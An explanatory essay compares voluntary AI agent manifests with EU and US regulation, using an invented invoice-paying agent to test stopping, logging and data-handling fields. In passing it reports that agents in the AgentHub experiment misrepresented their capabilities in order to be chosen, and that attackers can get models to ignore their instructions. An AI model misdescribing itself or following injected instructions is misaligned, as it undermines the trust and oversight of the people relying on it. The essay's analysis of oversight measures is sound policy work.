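# AI agent manifests: what voluntary declarations can achieve compared with regulation

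## What an agent manifest declares

An agent manifest is a file in which whoever runs an AI agent declares what the agent may do, who can stop it, what it records and how it handles data. They publish it before the agent acts, in a fixed structure that both software and people can read. Engineers proposed several such formats in 2025 and 2026. Publishing a manifest is voluntary, and most formats include no check that the contents are true. It is an open question whether such a declaration can serve as evidence when someone has to answer for an agent's mistake, and how much accountability must come from law or independent inspectors instead.

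An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps by itself, using tools such as email, databases or payment systems. An agent can send a reply to a supplier, update the accounts and pay the bill, whereas a chatbot can draft the reply and a person then decides whether to send it. *ADL* (2026), one of the proposed manifest formats, takes its vocabulary from the international standard ISO/IEC 22989 and describes an agent as a system that perceives its surroundings and acts in pursuit of goals.

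Marlow Tiles, an invented company, uses an agent to pay its invoices. The agent reads the invoices that arrive by email, matches them to purchase orders and instructs the bank. The firm that develops and sells the agent is the provider, and Marlow, which uses it in its own work, is the deployer. Marlow's suppliers see only the emails and the payments, so they cannot distinguish a well-controlled agent from an uncontrolled one until something goes wrong. If the agent pays the wrong account twice, they cannot tell whether anyone can stop it before the third payment, because any control for that is in an administration panel inside Marlow or the provider. The logs are on servers that suppliers cannot access. An invoice from a self-employed tiler includes a name, a home address and a bank account number, and the agent may pass all of it to a language model that another company hosts abroad. Marlow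 itself may not know every step, since it bought the agent from someone else.

### The Agent Manifest specification, field by field

Agent Manifest v1.0 is the format that addresses those unknowns most directly. Hernán Capucci (2026) published it as an open specification, *Agent Manifest*, on GitHub, where programmers share code. Each manifest is a JSON file, plain text arranged as named fields with values. A second file, the schema, defines which fields a manifest has and what kind of value each can hold.

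A manifest for Marlow's agent could look like this. The ratings and codes come from Capucci's samples, while the descriptions and forbidden actions fit Marlow's case. A real file would also give the schema's address.

```json
{
  "manifest_version": "1.0",
  "agent_id": "marlow.invoice.payer",
  "agent_name": "Invoice Payer",
  "agent_version": "1.0.0",
  "owner": { "type": "organization", "identifier": "Marlow Tiles" },
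  "contact": { "email": "payables@marlow.example" },
  "purpose": {
    "primary_code": "general.assistance",
    "description": "Matches supplier invoices to orders and pays them."
  },
  "autonomy": { "level": 1 },
  "risk_profile": { "level": "low" },
  "forbidden_actions": [
    "pay_over_5000_euros_without_approval",
    "pay_supplier_not_on_approved_list"
  ],
  "data_handling": { "stores_personal_data": false },
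  "stopping_authority": {
    "stoppable_by": ["owner"],
    "stages": ["pre-execution", "mid-execution"],
    "mechanism": "Finance manager halts the agent from the payments dashboard."
  },
  "audit_surface": {
    "logging": "basic",
    "reconstructability": "partial",
    "opacity_declared": false
  }
}
```

The opening fields identify the agent, its version and its owner. Capucci's samples list one owner and have no separate field for the provider, so a supplier who reads this file learns that Marlow runs the agent but not who built it. That could matter a good deal if the fault is in the software.

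The `autonomy` and `risk_profile` fields each hold a single rating. Both samples in the README, the specification's introductory document, use level 1 and "low" without explaining either. Marlow has rated an agent that spends money as low-risk, and nothing in the README rules that out. Jernalczyk's draft for websites, a different proposal also called AgentManifest, is stricter because it defines each rating. A low-risk capability is public and read-only, and a payment is always critical, so Marlow's rating would be wrong under that draft. Every critical action also needs explicit consent and an audit record.

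`forbidden_actions` lists what the agent will not do. One of Capucci's samples rules out irreversible actions and the other rules out financial transactions. Marlow can use neither, because the agent's job is to pay people, so it has written two limits of its own. According to the README, a manifest may include tool access and the conditions of human oversight, but neither sample has a field for them, so Marlow put its 5,000-euro approval rule in this list. Listing the rule does not enforce it, and a payment of 6,000 euros will go through unless somebody has also built the rule into the agent or the bank account.

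`stopping_authority` covers the ability of a named person or system to halt an agent before or during a task. Capucci's fuller sample specifies who may halt the agent, how, and at which stages. The stages are probably the most useful part for Marlow's suppliers, because if Marlow can only disable the agent between runs, the agent will finish any batch of payments it has started. But Capucci's shorter sample omits the stages and gives only a manual switch in the hosting interface, so they are apparently optional. Even an accurate entry can leave a good deal unspecified. The "owner" here is a company, and Marlow names a finance manager in the free text only by choice. Neither sample specifies a response time, a deputy for when that manager is on holiday, or what happens to a payment instruction the bank has already received.

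An audit log records what an agent did so that others can reconstruct it later. Under `audit_surface`, both samples rate logging as "basic" and reconstructability as "partial", but the README defines neither word. Basic logging might mean one line per payment, with a time and an amount, or a full record of each invoice the agent read, the order it matched and the reason it gave. An investigator who wants to know why the agent paid a forged invoice needs the full record, and could not tell from Marlow's manifest whether one exists. When a format leaves a word like "basic" undefined, a deployer can hardly write anything false with it, so the declaration is poor evidence of what the deployer logs. The samples also have no field for how long the deployer keeps the log, who may read it or whether anyone can alter it.

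In both samples, `data_handling` contains a single true-or-false value for whether the agent stores personal data. Suppose Marlow's agent sends each invoice to a model that another company hosts and keeps no copy itself. Marlow could then answer "false" in good faith, even though the other company has received the tiler's home address and bank details. The tiler would want to know where the data went, which the field doesn't record.

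Capucci advertises that a developer can add a manifest in under five minutes by copying the sample, running an automatic check, and committing the file to the project's code. But the sample comes with answers filled in, including "false" for storing personal data. A hurried developer who changes only the names will publish a complete set of claims that nobody has checked against the agent.

Capucci acknowledges the format's limits in the README, which says that a manifest "defines what an agent *declares* — not what it *does*". Capucci assigns the format to a declaration layer and leaves checking to a separate enforcement layer of validators, policy engines and audit systems, adding that "without validation, accountability erodes". The project's overview page, Agent Manifest, makes a stronger claim. It presents a manifest as a commitment and argues that a public declaration under a known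 identity "creates accountability through visibility, not through enforcement". This is partly right, since Marlow will find it awkward to deny a claim that it published under its own name. But only the claim becomes visible, so the suppliers can read that a finance manager is able to halt the agent but still cannot see the dashboard.

### Valid, signed and true

The automatic check in Capucci's instructions is schema validation, in which a program called a validator compares the manifest with the schema. If Marlow leaves out a required field, or writes "no" where the schema calls for true or false, the validator rejects the file. This is useful because software that reads thousands of manifests needs them all to have the same structure, and a missing field at least gives people a reason to ask why.

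Suppose that at Marlow the payments dashboard can only prevent the next run, not halt the current one, that the provider switched logging off in the spring to save on storage, and that the agent has kept a copy of every invoice since its first day. The manifest above is then false in its stopping, logging and data fields, but the validator returns the same result as before because it checks only the two files. An honest competitor who declares weaker controls fails validation if they misspell the name of a required field.

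A grade can hide this difference. *Probe Coverage*, from the documentation for another manifest format, AgentSpec, sorts the format's checks by the evidence behind them. Some only read the manifest, some test whether a service responds over the network, and some use events recorded while the agent was running. This division is sensible and more than most formats offer, but the overall grade from A to F depends only on the checks that read the manifest. The better evidence from the other checks appears only as a label next to the grade.

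A manifest can also be signed. The signer's software combines the text of the file with a secret key to produce a short code, and anyone who has the matching public key can test whether the code and text belong together. *Autonomous Agent Interchange Format (AAIF)* (van Bussel, 2026) proposes a portable definition of an agent that includes a field for such a code. If somebody changes Marlow's limit from 5,000 to 50,000 euros after signing, the test fails. A signature that passes is good evidence of integrity (nobody has altered the statement since it was signed) and of origin (it came from whoever holds the secret key). It is not evidence that the statement is true, because Marlow can sign the false manifest too. Capucci's samples have no signature field, so a reader has to rely on where the file was found, for instance on Marlow's own website.

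To check whether a manifest is true, someone has to examine the agent, the company or the records, and some of this can be done by technical means. Marlow's manifest is for version 1.0.0, and an update to the agent can make it false even if nobody edits the file. An inspector could check on the day of publication whether the agent stores personal data. Other fields are promises about future conduct, such as Marlow's promise never to pay an unlisted supplier, and checking that one means going through the payments made over the following months.

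A small experiment suggests that agents do misdescribe themselves in practice. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer et al., 2025) ran eight live agents in four pairs with overlapping skills, and tested whether software could pick the right one for each of 24 deliberately ambiguous requests. Matching the requests against the agents' written descriptions ranked the right agent first in about 83% of cases and took around half a second. With an added stage that interviewed the leading candidates, the figure was about 74% and the process took 101 seconds, although the right agent was in the top three slightly more often. With only 24 requests, the gap between 83% and 74% is just two or three cases. The paper also reports that agents misrepresented their capabilities in order to be chosen. It doesn't count how often this happened, but the observation is a reason to doubt that asking an agent about itself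 will settle whether its description is true.

### Other formats

Capucci's format is one of several, and most of the others have a different purpose. The best established is the Agent Card of A2A, a protocol for messages between agents that Google introduced in 2025 and later handed to the Linux Foundation. Van Bussel describes the card as a deliberately thin document that advertises an agent's identity, capabilities and address. Someone who wants to hire an agent needs this information, but it doesn't show who can stop the agent.

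AGNTCY's *Agent Manifest*, which is unrelated to Capucci's format of the same name, is mainly for developers who want to install an agent or connect to it. It covers what the agent can do, the form of its inputs and outputs, how to deploy it and which other agents it depends on. The list of dependencies would be useful in an investigation, since Marlow's agent might hand part of its work to another firm's. The format also has a section on interrupts, but it uses the word for points at which the agent itself pauses to ask for input and then resumes. In AGNTCY's sample, a mail-writing agent uses an interrupt to ask for the user's approval before it sends a message. This is a safeguard if the agent reaches the pause, but it does not let anyone halt an agent that has not asked for input.

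AAIF goes furthest on logging and data. If the audit log field in its compliance block is set to true, the platform running the agent must keep an append-only log that reveals tampering. Other fields restrict the region in which the agent's model providers operate and set how the platform treats personal data. Another requires the platform to get human approval before the agent uses any tool that changes something, and the platform must abort any run that exceeds a time limit. For Marlow, these fields would be much more informative than "basic" and "partial". The format has no field for naming a person who may stop the agent midway.

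AAIF also differs from Capucci's format in that a platform loads the file to run the agent, so changing the approval field should change what the agent can do. Capucci's manifest only describes the agent, which runs the same way whatever the file contains. Pautsch and colleagues draw a similar comparison with Android, where an app lists its permissions in a manifest and the operating system checks the list when the user installs and runs the app. A declaration that controls what the software can do is much more likely to be true than one written separately.

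That holds only if the platform obeys the file, and the AAIF draft has two rules on this that are hard to reconcile. It requires platforms to enforce the compliance fields and forbids them to drop constraints silently. But it also lets an agent's author choose a safety level, and at the lowest level a platform that lacks a required capability, such as audit logging or human approval, logs a warning and carries on without it. A supplier reading the file would have to check the safety level before giving any weight to the rest.

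Researchers have built a prototype of AgentHub, a registry, or catalogue, from which people and software choose agents. Its manifest lists an agent's permissions, including data handling and access to networks, files and tools. It also has an evidence policy, which states what kinds of evidence a reader should expect for the agent's claims and how recent it must be. Each piece of evidence is a separate record for one version of the agent, with the method, inputs and outputs, so that a third party can repeat the test. No other format in this comparison has a built-in way to back up a claim. But the evidence covers capabilities, such as whether an agent can review code, and a benchmark of that kind would not show that Marlow's finance manager can stop a payment run. AgentHub also keeps a permanent log of when each version became active, deprecated or revoked, but the log does not record what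 the agent did on a given day. Revoking a version removes it from the catalogue's results but does not itself halt a copy that is already running.

| Format | Interruption | Logging | Data handling | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Manifest v1.0 | Who, how and at which stages | One-word ratings | Whether the agent stores personal data | One author's open specification |
| A2A Agent Card | No | No | No | Part of an established protocol |
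| AGNTCY manifest | Only pauses that the agent initiates | No | No | Documentation of an open-source project |
| AAIF | Human approval and time limits, no named person | Tamper-evident log | Region and treatment of personal data | Individual Internet-Draft |
| AgentHub manifest | No | Only changes in a version's status | As part of permissions | Research prototype |

The labels on these documents can make them look more official than they are. AAIF is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual draft, which no IETF working group has adopted, and it will expire on 27 December 2026 unless its author renews or replaces it. Capucci's specification is labelled "Standards Track", but the README names no standards body. The specification also has a DOI, a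 permanent identifier like those given to journal articles, because Capucci deposited a copy in the Zenodo archive on 2 March as *Agent Manifest v1.0.0* (Capucci, 2026). Such a deposit makes a document citable but involves no review of its merits.

Capucci's format had almost no adoption when a software catalogue recorded it in spring 2026. Its GitHub repository had one star (a user's bookmark), later two, and nobody had copied it to develop it further. *Agent Manifest Dataset* (Capucci, 2026) presents a public register of manifests as a historical record and an "auditable governance layer". The register also had one star, and the example entry in its description bears the name of the project's own registration service. Stars are a crude measure, since companies can use a format without bookmarking it. But the argument for the format rests on visibility, which depends on people reading the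 manifests, and there is little sign so far that they do.

A2A is in a much stronger position, and the other proposals build around it. An AAIF file can generate an Agent Card, and AgentHub can store one alongside its own manifest. A newer proposal from August 2026, the *ARD Specification* by Bu, Guha and Smith (2026), whose authors include engineers at Google and Hugging Face, would let AI systems search for agents and tools, including A2A agents, much as people search the web. The *ARD Specification* mentions that a search service could use compliance information to choose results. If that happens, Marlow would have a commercial reason both to publish a manifest and to make it look good.

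### First-party and third-party assessment

The international standard ISO/IEC 17000 provides terms for who stands behind a claim. It defines conformity assessment as showing that a product, service or organisation meets stated requirements. The supplier checks its own product in a first-party assessment, a customer checks it in a second-party assessment, and a body that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user checks it in a third-party assessment. The standard calls a supplier's own statement of conformity a declaration and reserves "certification" for statements by third parties.

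Marlow's manifest is a first-party statement, and it would still be one if the provider had written it. If Marlow's bank had its own engineers try the stop button before giving the agent access to an account, that would be a second-party assessment. An assessment by an outside audit firm with no stake in the agent would be third-party. AAIF's seven conformance levels are also first-party. Van Bussel provides for no certifying authority and has suppliers certify themselves against a public set of tests, reasoning that anyone can rerun the tests and expose a false claim. That is a fair point about the format, and it makes lying about conformance risky. But for an agent's definition, the "Enterprise" level requires, among other things, that the audit-log field is set to true and that a signature is present. Rerunning that test would confirm what is in the file without checking Marlow's actual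 log.

First-party declarations can be rigorous. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 17050, requires a supplier declaring conformity to identify itself and the product, list the requirements that the product meets, and date and sign the document. The standard's second part covers the supporting documentation, such as test results, that the supplier keeps so that others can examine the basis of the claim. Marlow's manifest names the supplier and the product, but it has no date, signature, supporting documentation or list of requirements. The missing list is probably the most serious gap. EU law sets logging and stopping requirements for some AI systems, and a supplier could declare that it meets those, but "basic" logging does not refer to any requirement. Marlow's file can be shown to meet only the schema's requirements, which cover the structure of the file.

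## The case for voluntary declaration

The case for publishing a manifest voluntarily is that a public promise, made before anything goes wrong, gives other people something to hold its author to. People who favour voluntary declaration mostly accept, as Capucci does, that a manifest cannot prove how an agent behaves.

Suppose Marlow's agent sends a tiler's money to someone who is not on the approved list of suppliers. Marlow's manifest promised that the agent would never pay an unlisted supplier, so the tiler can point to the promise that the payment broke. Without the manifest, Marlow could describe its controls afterwards in whatever way suited it. Capucci wants readers to know an agent's identity and limits before it acts, rather than work them out from logs later, and argues that a declaration creates "a record, a reference point, and an implicit commitment".

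For this to work, somebody outside Marlow has to notice the breach, and Marlow has to lose something when they do. The tiler will notice a missing payment within weeks, but nobody outside is likely to notice that the agent keeps copies of invoices, so publicity does little to enforce the data-handling field. Marlow could lose customers, a contract or, depending on the law on false statements, a court case. The original declaration also has to remain available. Marlow can edit the file on its own website the day after the payment, and since Capucci's samples have no date, the tiler would need an older copy to prove what Marlow had promised. Capucci's public register could supply one if Marlow had entered its manifest there, because the register is on GitHub, which keeps earlier versions of files.

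### NIST's initiative

The United States government also prefers voluntary methods for agents, although its work has centred on security and identity rather than manifests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, launched a programme for agents in February 2026. Under the programme, described in *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST writes voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, helps open-source developers with the protocols that connect agents, and researches how agents prove their identity. The stated aims are public confidence in agents and "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

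Industry largely welcomed this approach. In January, NIST (2026) had asked for advice on agent security to inform voluntary guidelines, and it received more than 80 substantive comments. According to the Technology Policy Institute's roundup of the filings, *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the most common request was to extend existing security frameworks rather than build a new regime, and trade associations wanted voluntary, non-prescriptive guidance. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by leading AI companies, called best-practice guidance essential for building trust in agents.

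The Technology Policy Institute reports that in the same filings, the Frontier Model Forum and several technology companies want at least one layer of enforcement outside the model, which applies the same rule every time, because attackers can get a model to ignore its instructions. These companies want to choose their own controls, but even in their view it is not enough for Marlow to declare its 5,000-euro limit, because something outside the model also needs to enforce it.

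At the launch, NIST promised research, guidelines and other deliverables "in the coming months", as ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reported. The document closest to a manifest is a slightly earlier draft, published on 5 February. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks what metadata an agent's identity needs, and whether that metadata should be fixed or vary with the task. A summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security*, describes a planned demonstration in enterprise settings with commercially available products. That would help Marlow keep track of its own agent, but it would be less useful to a tiler outside the company.

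*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, May 2026) reported wide agreement among commenters that agents pose new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. Commenters wanted implementation guidance, information-sharing and standards from the government. NIST has also published blog posts on agent identity, including one that urges companies to build on existing identity standards and a later one, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October. In the same month, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents exceed their instructions, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

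These documents may be useful, but they are some way from a standard that Marlow could declare conformity with. The centre inside NIST that runs the initiative is also in a weak position. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre receives $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular AI systems perform. An industry-led approach depends less on government staff than regulation would, but somebody still has to bring competing companies together and keep the text current, and NIST has few resources for that.

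### A risk manifest that crosses borders

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, make the most developed case for machine-readable declarations. They start from the problem that companies already have to document the same AI system several times, because one country may class it as low-risk and another as high-risk. They propose a single AI risk manifest, which they compare to a nutrition label. Each state would keep its own legal thresholds and apply them to the same file. They call laws indispensable for setting and enforcing those thresholds and present the manifest as a complement.

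Their full example, for a tool that ranks job applications, is much more specific than Capucci's samples. Where Capucci has "basic" logging, this file gives a 30-day data retention period and a 24-hour deadline for alerts. It also declares a fallback, in which the tool stops ranking people and only summarises their applications. An inspector could check whether each of these statements is true. The benefit of a shared vocabulary is that the people who write declarations and the people who read them mean the same thing by a field.

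The vocabulary's fairness fields could let a single file serve states that set different limits, though they work less well when states want different measures. One entry reports a gap of 0.04 between genders in "equal opportunity", which measures how much more often the tool picks suitable candidates from one group than from another. The limit in the file is 0.05. A state with a limit of 0.03 could use the same figure to reject the tool, without asking for a new document. But another state might care about how often the tool picks people from each group, suitable or not. The gender entry doesn't contain that figure, and nobody can calculate it from the 0.04. Wasi and colleagues require developers to name the measure they used, so the second state could at least see that the file lacks the one it wants.

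Common fields also let software compare products. A buyer with forty candidate systems could rule out those that keep data for longer than a month, and a regulator could search thousands of files for a faulty version. But the figures have to come from comparable tests. In the example, the energy figure of 2.1 watt-hours per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) is listed with the type of chip, the load on it and the task it ran. If developers left those details out, software could still rank the products by energy use, but the ranking would mean little.

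Low cost is a large part of the appeal for small firms. A developer writes one file instead of several, and Wasi and colleagues expect open-source tools for generating and checking it to bring the cost of compliance close to zero. They also expect a technical format to change faster than a statute. Each version has a number, and the standards body can revise the module on bias without changing the one on energy. By comparison, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took six years from proposal to enforcement.

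One section of the manifest maps the system to the rules of each jurisdiction, such as its risk tier under the EU's AI Act. A US company would fill this in to sell in Europe, and no US regulator would have to enforce European law. The weakness is that the company chooses the tier. Marlow rated an agent that makes payments "low", and in this kind of manifest the same mistake would apply in every country where the provider sells. The proposal also suits models better than agents for now, because it mainly measures bias, energy use and the origin of data, and adds a module for agents only in the last of six planned stages.

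Wasi and colleagues cite as a precedent companies' use of ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, to put the GDPR into practice. The standard turned legal duties into routines that an auditor could check. But Wasi and colleagues also credit the GDPR's large penalties with forcing companies to act, so the example supports a voluntary standard backed by a binding law rather than a voluntary standard alone.

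### Adoption through procurement

A manifest format is of little use until many people publish in it, and few will publish until someone reads the manifests. Wasi and colleagues propose solving this through procurement. Large public buyers would require a manifest in their contracts within one to two years, and cloud companies would agree on one schema within about three. The international standards bodies might formally ratify it after four or five years.

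Wasi and colleagues model agent manifests on the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When someone finds a flaw in a common component, customers who have these lists can search them to see which of their programs contain it. President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, on cybersecurity, in May 2021. According to Wasi and colleagues, the order and the procurement mandates that followed made these lists a de facto requirement in the software supply chain, without any government having to negotiate a treaty.

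For companies that sell to the federal government, this is hard to call voluntary in substance. Wasi and colleagues write that such a document "becomes mandatory through procurement rather than law", but that understates the role of law, since an executive order is a legal instrument that binds agencies, which then bind their suppliers by contract. A vendor with only private customers had more freedom, unless those customers sold to the government and passed the demand on. The precedent is good evidence that a technical format can spread quickly when a very large buyer insists on it, but poor evidence that companies will publish when nobody does. Capucci's repository has two stars, which suggests that they won't.

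Procurement also gives leverage only to buyers. Marlow buys its agent, so it could refuse to sign until the provider supplied a manifest. Marlow's bank or a major customer could make a similar demand of Marlow. The tiler sells to Marlow and can demand very little. Manifests that spread this way will probably cover what buyers want to know, such as whether the agent works with their accounting software, before they cover what a supplier wants to know about who can stop a payment. A buyer can also scan a program to see whether its list of components is roughly right, but a scan can't check a claim about stopping a payment.

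### Sorting the cooperative from the rest

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) makes a different argument for voluntary files, which is that they let enforcers ignore the people who already behave well. The argument is about agent-permissions.json, a file in which websites publish their rules for visiting agents. Marlow's manifest instead contains an agent's claims about itself.

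They say site owners cannot tell a helpful agent from a harmful one, so many block everything that looks automated. With the file, a travel site could let agents check seat availability but require a human to approve any booking. Another rule might limit an agent to ten posts an hour. The software that operates the agent's browser reads the rules and blocks a forbidden click before it reaches the page. Site owners can then check whether an agent follows the published rules instead of guessing its intentions. They can admit the agents that do and spend money and attention on blocking the others.

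Marro and colleagues base their optimism on robots.txt, a plain text file that website owners have used since 1994 to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone. Nothing enforces it, yet the major search engines have consistently complied. Companies that scrape the web often ignore it because they want as much data as possible. Marro and colleagues conclude that a permission file cannot align incentives and can only help parties whose interests already align. They expect it to suit shops and booking services, which gain from agents' visits, much better than sites that depend on advertising. They also hope that the makers of popular agent software will turn compliance on by default.

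The argument is convincing for websites, mainly because a site owner can see what an agent does on the site, such as posting fifty times in an hour. Marlow's suppliers cannot observe its agent this way. A careless company can copy Capucci's sample, so having a manifest does not by itself show that Marlow is cooperative. It would do so only if false claims had serious consequences for the company or if careful companies were much more likely to publish manifests. Settling the second point requires evidence on who joins voluntary schemes. An agent manifest could still save an inspector some time, since a company that publishes nothing, or admits that nobody can stop its agent, is a sensible place to start.

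### Lagging standards and the advantage of incumbents

Critics argue that AI changes too quickly for standards. By the time most companies have adopted a format, it may describe systems that nobody uses, and an early standard can lock in a poor design. Wasi and colleagues reply that the lack of a standard also slows developers, who have to adapt the same product to each country's paperwork. They want the standard to specify what a company must demonstrate and leave the method open. They concede that constant updates would exhaust companies and force them to recertify, so they propose a core that changes every few years and modules that change faster.

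How much the lag matters depends on the field. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that methods for testing how agents drift from their task, or resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, are still underdeveloped. A standard score for either could be obsolete before standards bodies ratify it. But the question of who can halt an agent mid-task will make as much sense in five years as it does now. A standard limited to stopping, logging and data handling could probably remain useful through several generations of models, and those are the fields Marlow's suppliers need.

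The other common objection is that standards favour large companies, which have lawyers and compliance departments. Wasi and colleagues accept that incumbents have captured technical standards before, and want open governance and free tools to prevent it. They add that differing national rules already burden small firms more than large ones. That is a fair answer for a small developer that exports, but a new format only adds work for a firm that sells in one country. In the filings to NIST, the App Association, which also wants voluntary guidance, warned that guidance that assumes everyone has the capacity of the largest technology companies would lock small developers out.

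A manifest is cheap to write, but the evidence that makes it useful costs more to produce. The job-application example cites a test on 50,000 records and a third party's report, and no free tool will produce those for a small company. A five-minute manifest is affordable because it requires no evidence. The provider could make evidence more affordable by paying for the tests once and spreading the cost over all its customers. Marlow would then add only the details specific to its own use, such as the name of the person who can stop the agent.

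## The case for binding regulation

The main argument for regulating agents rather than relying on manifests is that a law can require evidence from every company in its scope, including those that would rather publish nothing, and can punish companies that make the evidence up. The most comprehensive law to test this argument on is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, puts most of its duties on a class of "high-risk" systems and imposes much lighter duties on the rest. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties until at least December 2027.

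### Duties on logging and stopping

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current requirements for high-risk systems. Several of them address the same matters as Marlow's manifest. Marlow's agent would not count as high-risk, but the comparison shows what the law would require if it did.

| Subject | Marlow's manifest | Duty for a high-risk system | Article |
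|---|---|---|---|
| What the log contains | "Basic" logging, "partial" reconstructability | Automatic recording of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system | 12 |
| How long the log lasts | No field | At least six months, for logs that the provider or deployer controls | 19 and 26 |
| Who oversees the agent | The owner, with a finance manager in the free text | People with the necessary competence, training and authority | 26 |
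| How someone stops it | From a dashboard, before or during a run | A stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state | 14 |
| What the deployer learns | No field | Instructions that explain the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect the logs | 13 |
| Personal data | Whether the agent stores any | The GDPR continues to apply | 2 |

Article 14 makes the means of stopping an agent part of the product's design. A high-risk agent whose dashboard can only prevent the next run would therefore probably break the law, however good its paperwork. Article 14 also refers to halting in a "safe state", which the manifest does not cover. Stopping a payment run halfway could leave Marlow's accounts out of step with its bank's records.

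The Act still leaves much unspecified. It sets no response time for the stop button, and the overseer's powers need only be "appropriate and proportionate". Article 12 states the log's purposes but not its contents. Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a minimum list of contents, which includes the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. The provider of a payment agent could argue that it only needs to log times and amounts, and such a log would be little better than "basic".

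### Which agents fall outside the high-risk class

Whether an agent is high-risk under the Act depends on what people use it for, not on how much it can do by itself. An agent can qualify under Annex III, which lists eight areas of use, including hiring, education, law enforcement and access to credit. It can also qualify under Annex I, which covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

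*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into nine categories of use and lists the laws that apply to each. Its finance agent extracts data from invoices, checks them against purchase orders, routes them for approval and triggers payment, which is very close to what Marlow's agent does. This finance agent falls under the GDPR and becomes high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness. The paper always classes an agent that screens job applications as high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also finds that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk, and that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to the high-risk class.

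So the class can include a tool that only ranks CVs but exclude an agent that can empty a company's bank account. This is because the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas a wrong payment mostly costs money. But for a tiler waiting to be paid, the agent's power to move money matters most.

Even in a listed area, a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider documents its own assessment and registers the system, using a form that the Omnibus shortened. The authorities can ask to see the assessment, and under Article 80 they can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Nobody has a comparable power over the "low" rating in Marlow's manifest. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the European Commission has also drafted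 guidelines on which systems pose a significant risk.

A few duties also apply to agents outside the high-risk class. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and this probably covers an agent that writes to suppliers. Providers and deployers must also support their staff in learning about AI. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct for applying some of the high-risk requirements to other systems. So for most of what Marlow's suppliers want to know, the Act relies on voluntary commitments, and a manifest would be a reasonable place to publish one.

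### Data handling under the GDPR

The GDPR has no such high-risk threshold and already applies to Marlow's agent. In the Omnibus, the European Union kept the rule that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from narrow exceptions such as using sensitive data to detect bias.

The tiler's name, home address and bank details are personal data, and the GDPR covers both storing and sharing them. Marlow decides why and how the agent uses the data, which makes it the "controller", the party responsible for them. It must tell the tiler who receives the data (or at least what kinds of company do), whether the data leave the EU, and how long it will keep them. Marlow could therefore break the law by not naming the kind of company that receives the invoices, even if its manifest is accurate. If another company hosts the language model and handles the data on Marlow's behalf, Marlow needs a binding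 contract with that company. The tiler can also ask for a copy of the data. The most serious breaches carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

The protection covers people, so a supplier that is a limited company gets very little from it. A privacy notice is also a self-declaration, and the tiler cannot tell whether it is accurate. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the AI Act does too little about agents that carry personal data from one setting into another. For example, an agent with access to Marlow's email could read that the tiler has been ill and use this when somebody asks whether to offer the tiler a contract.

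### Conformity assessment, step by step

If the provider adds a feature that scores self-employed customers before Marlow lets them buy tiles on credit, the agent falls under one of the areas in Annex III. Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment before selling it.

The provider first needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for how it designs, tests and changes the product, manages data and reports serious incidents. The procedures must also state which managers and staff are responsible for each part. The provider then writes the technical documentation, which must show that the agent meets the requirements, including those on logging, oversight and accuracy. Small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified documentation form that the Commission has to produce.

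For most uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment without outside involvement, under the "internal control" procedure in Annex VI. It checks that its quality system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the product after sale match that documentation.

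Under the alternative, Annex VII, a notified body (an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the task) examines the quality system and the documentation. It can ask for more tests, and if satisfied, it issues a certificate. According to the European Union, biometric systems are currently the only part of Annex III for which outside assessment can be necessary. Products under Annex I follow the procedure in their own safety laws, which often involves a notified body. The Omnibus also added a list of codes for the types of AI that each notified body may assess, and the code for emerging technologies includes "Agentic AI". A notified body therefore needs the right competence before it assesses an agent, though the code doesn't make outside assessment compulsory for agents.

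The provider next draws up the EU declaration of conformity, the legal document that most resembles a manifest. It identifies the system and states that it meets the requirements. Unlike Marlow's manifest, the declaration also has a date, a signature and references to any standards the provider used. The clumsy wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 47*, "written machine readable, physical or electronically signed", seems to permit a machine-readable declaration without requiring one. Bauer Group's own model form, *Template*, already generates the declaration from a JSON file, so there is no technical obstacle to putting the same content in a manifest.

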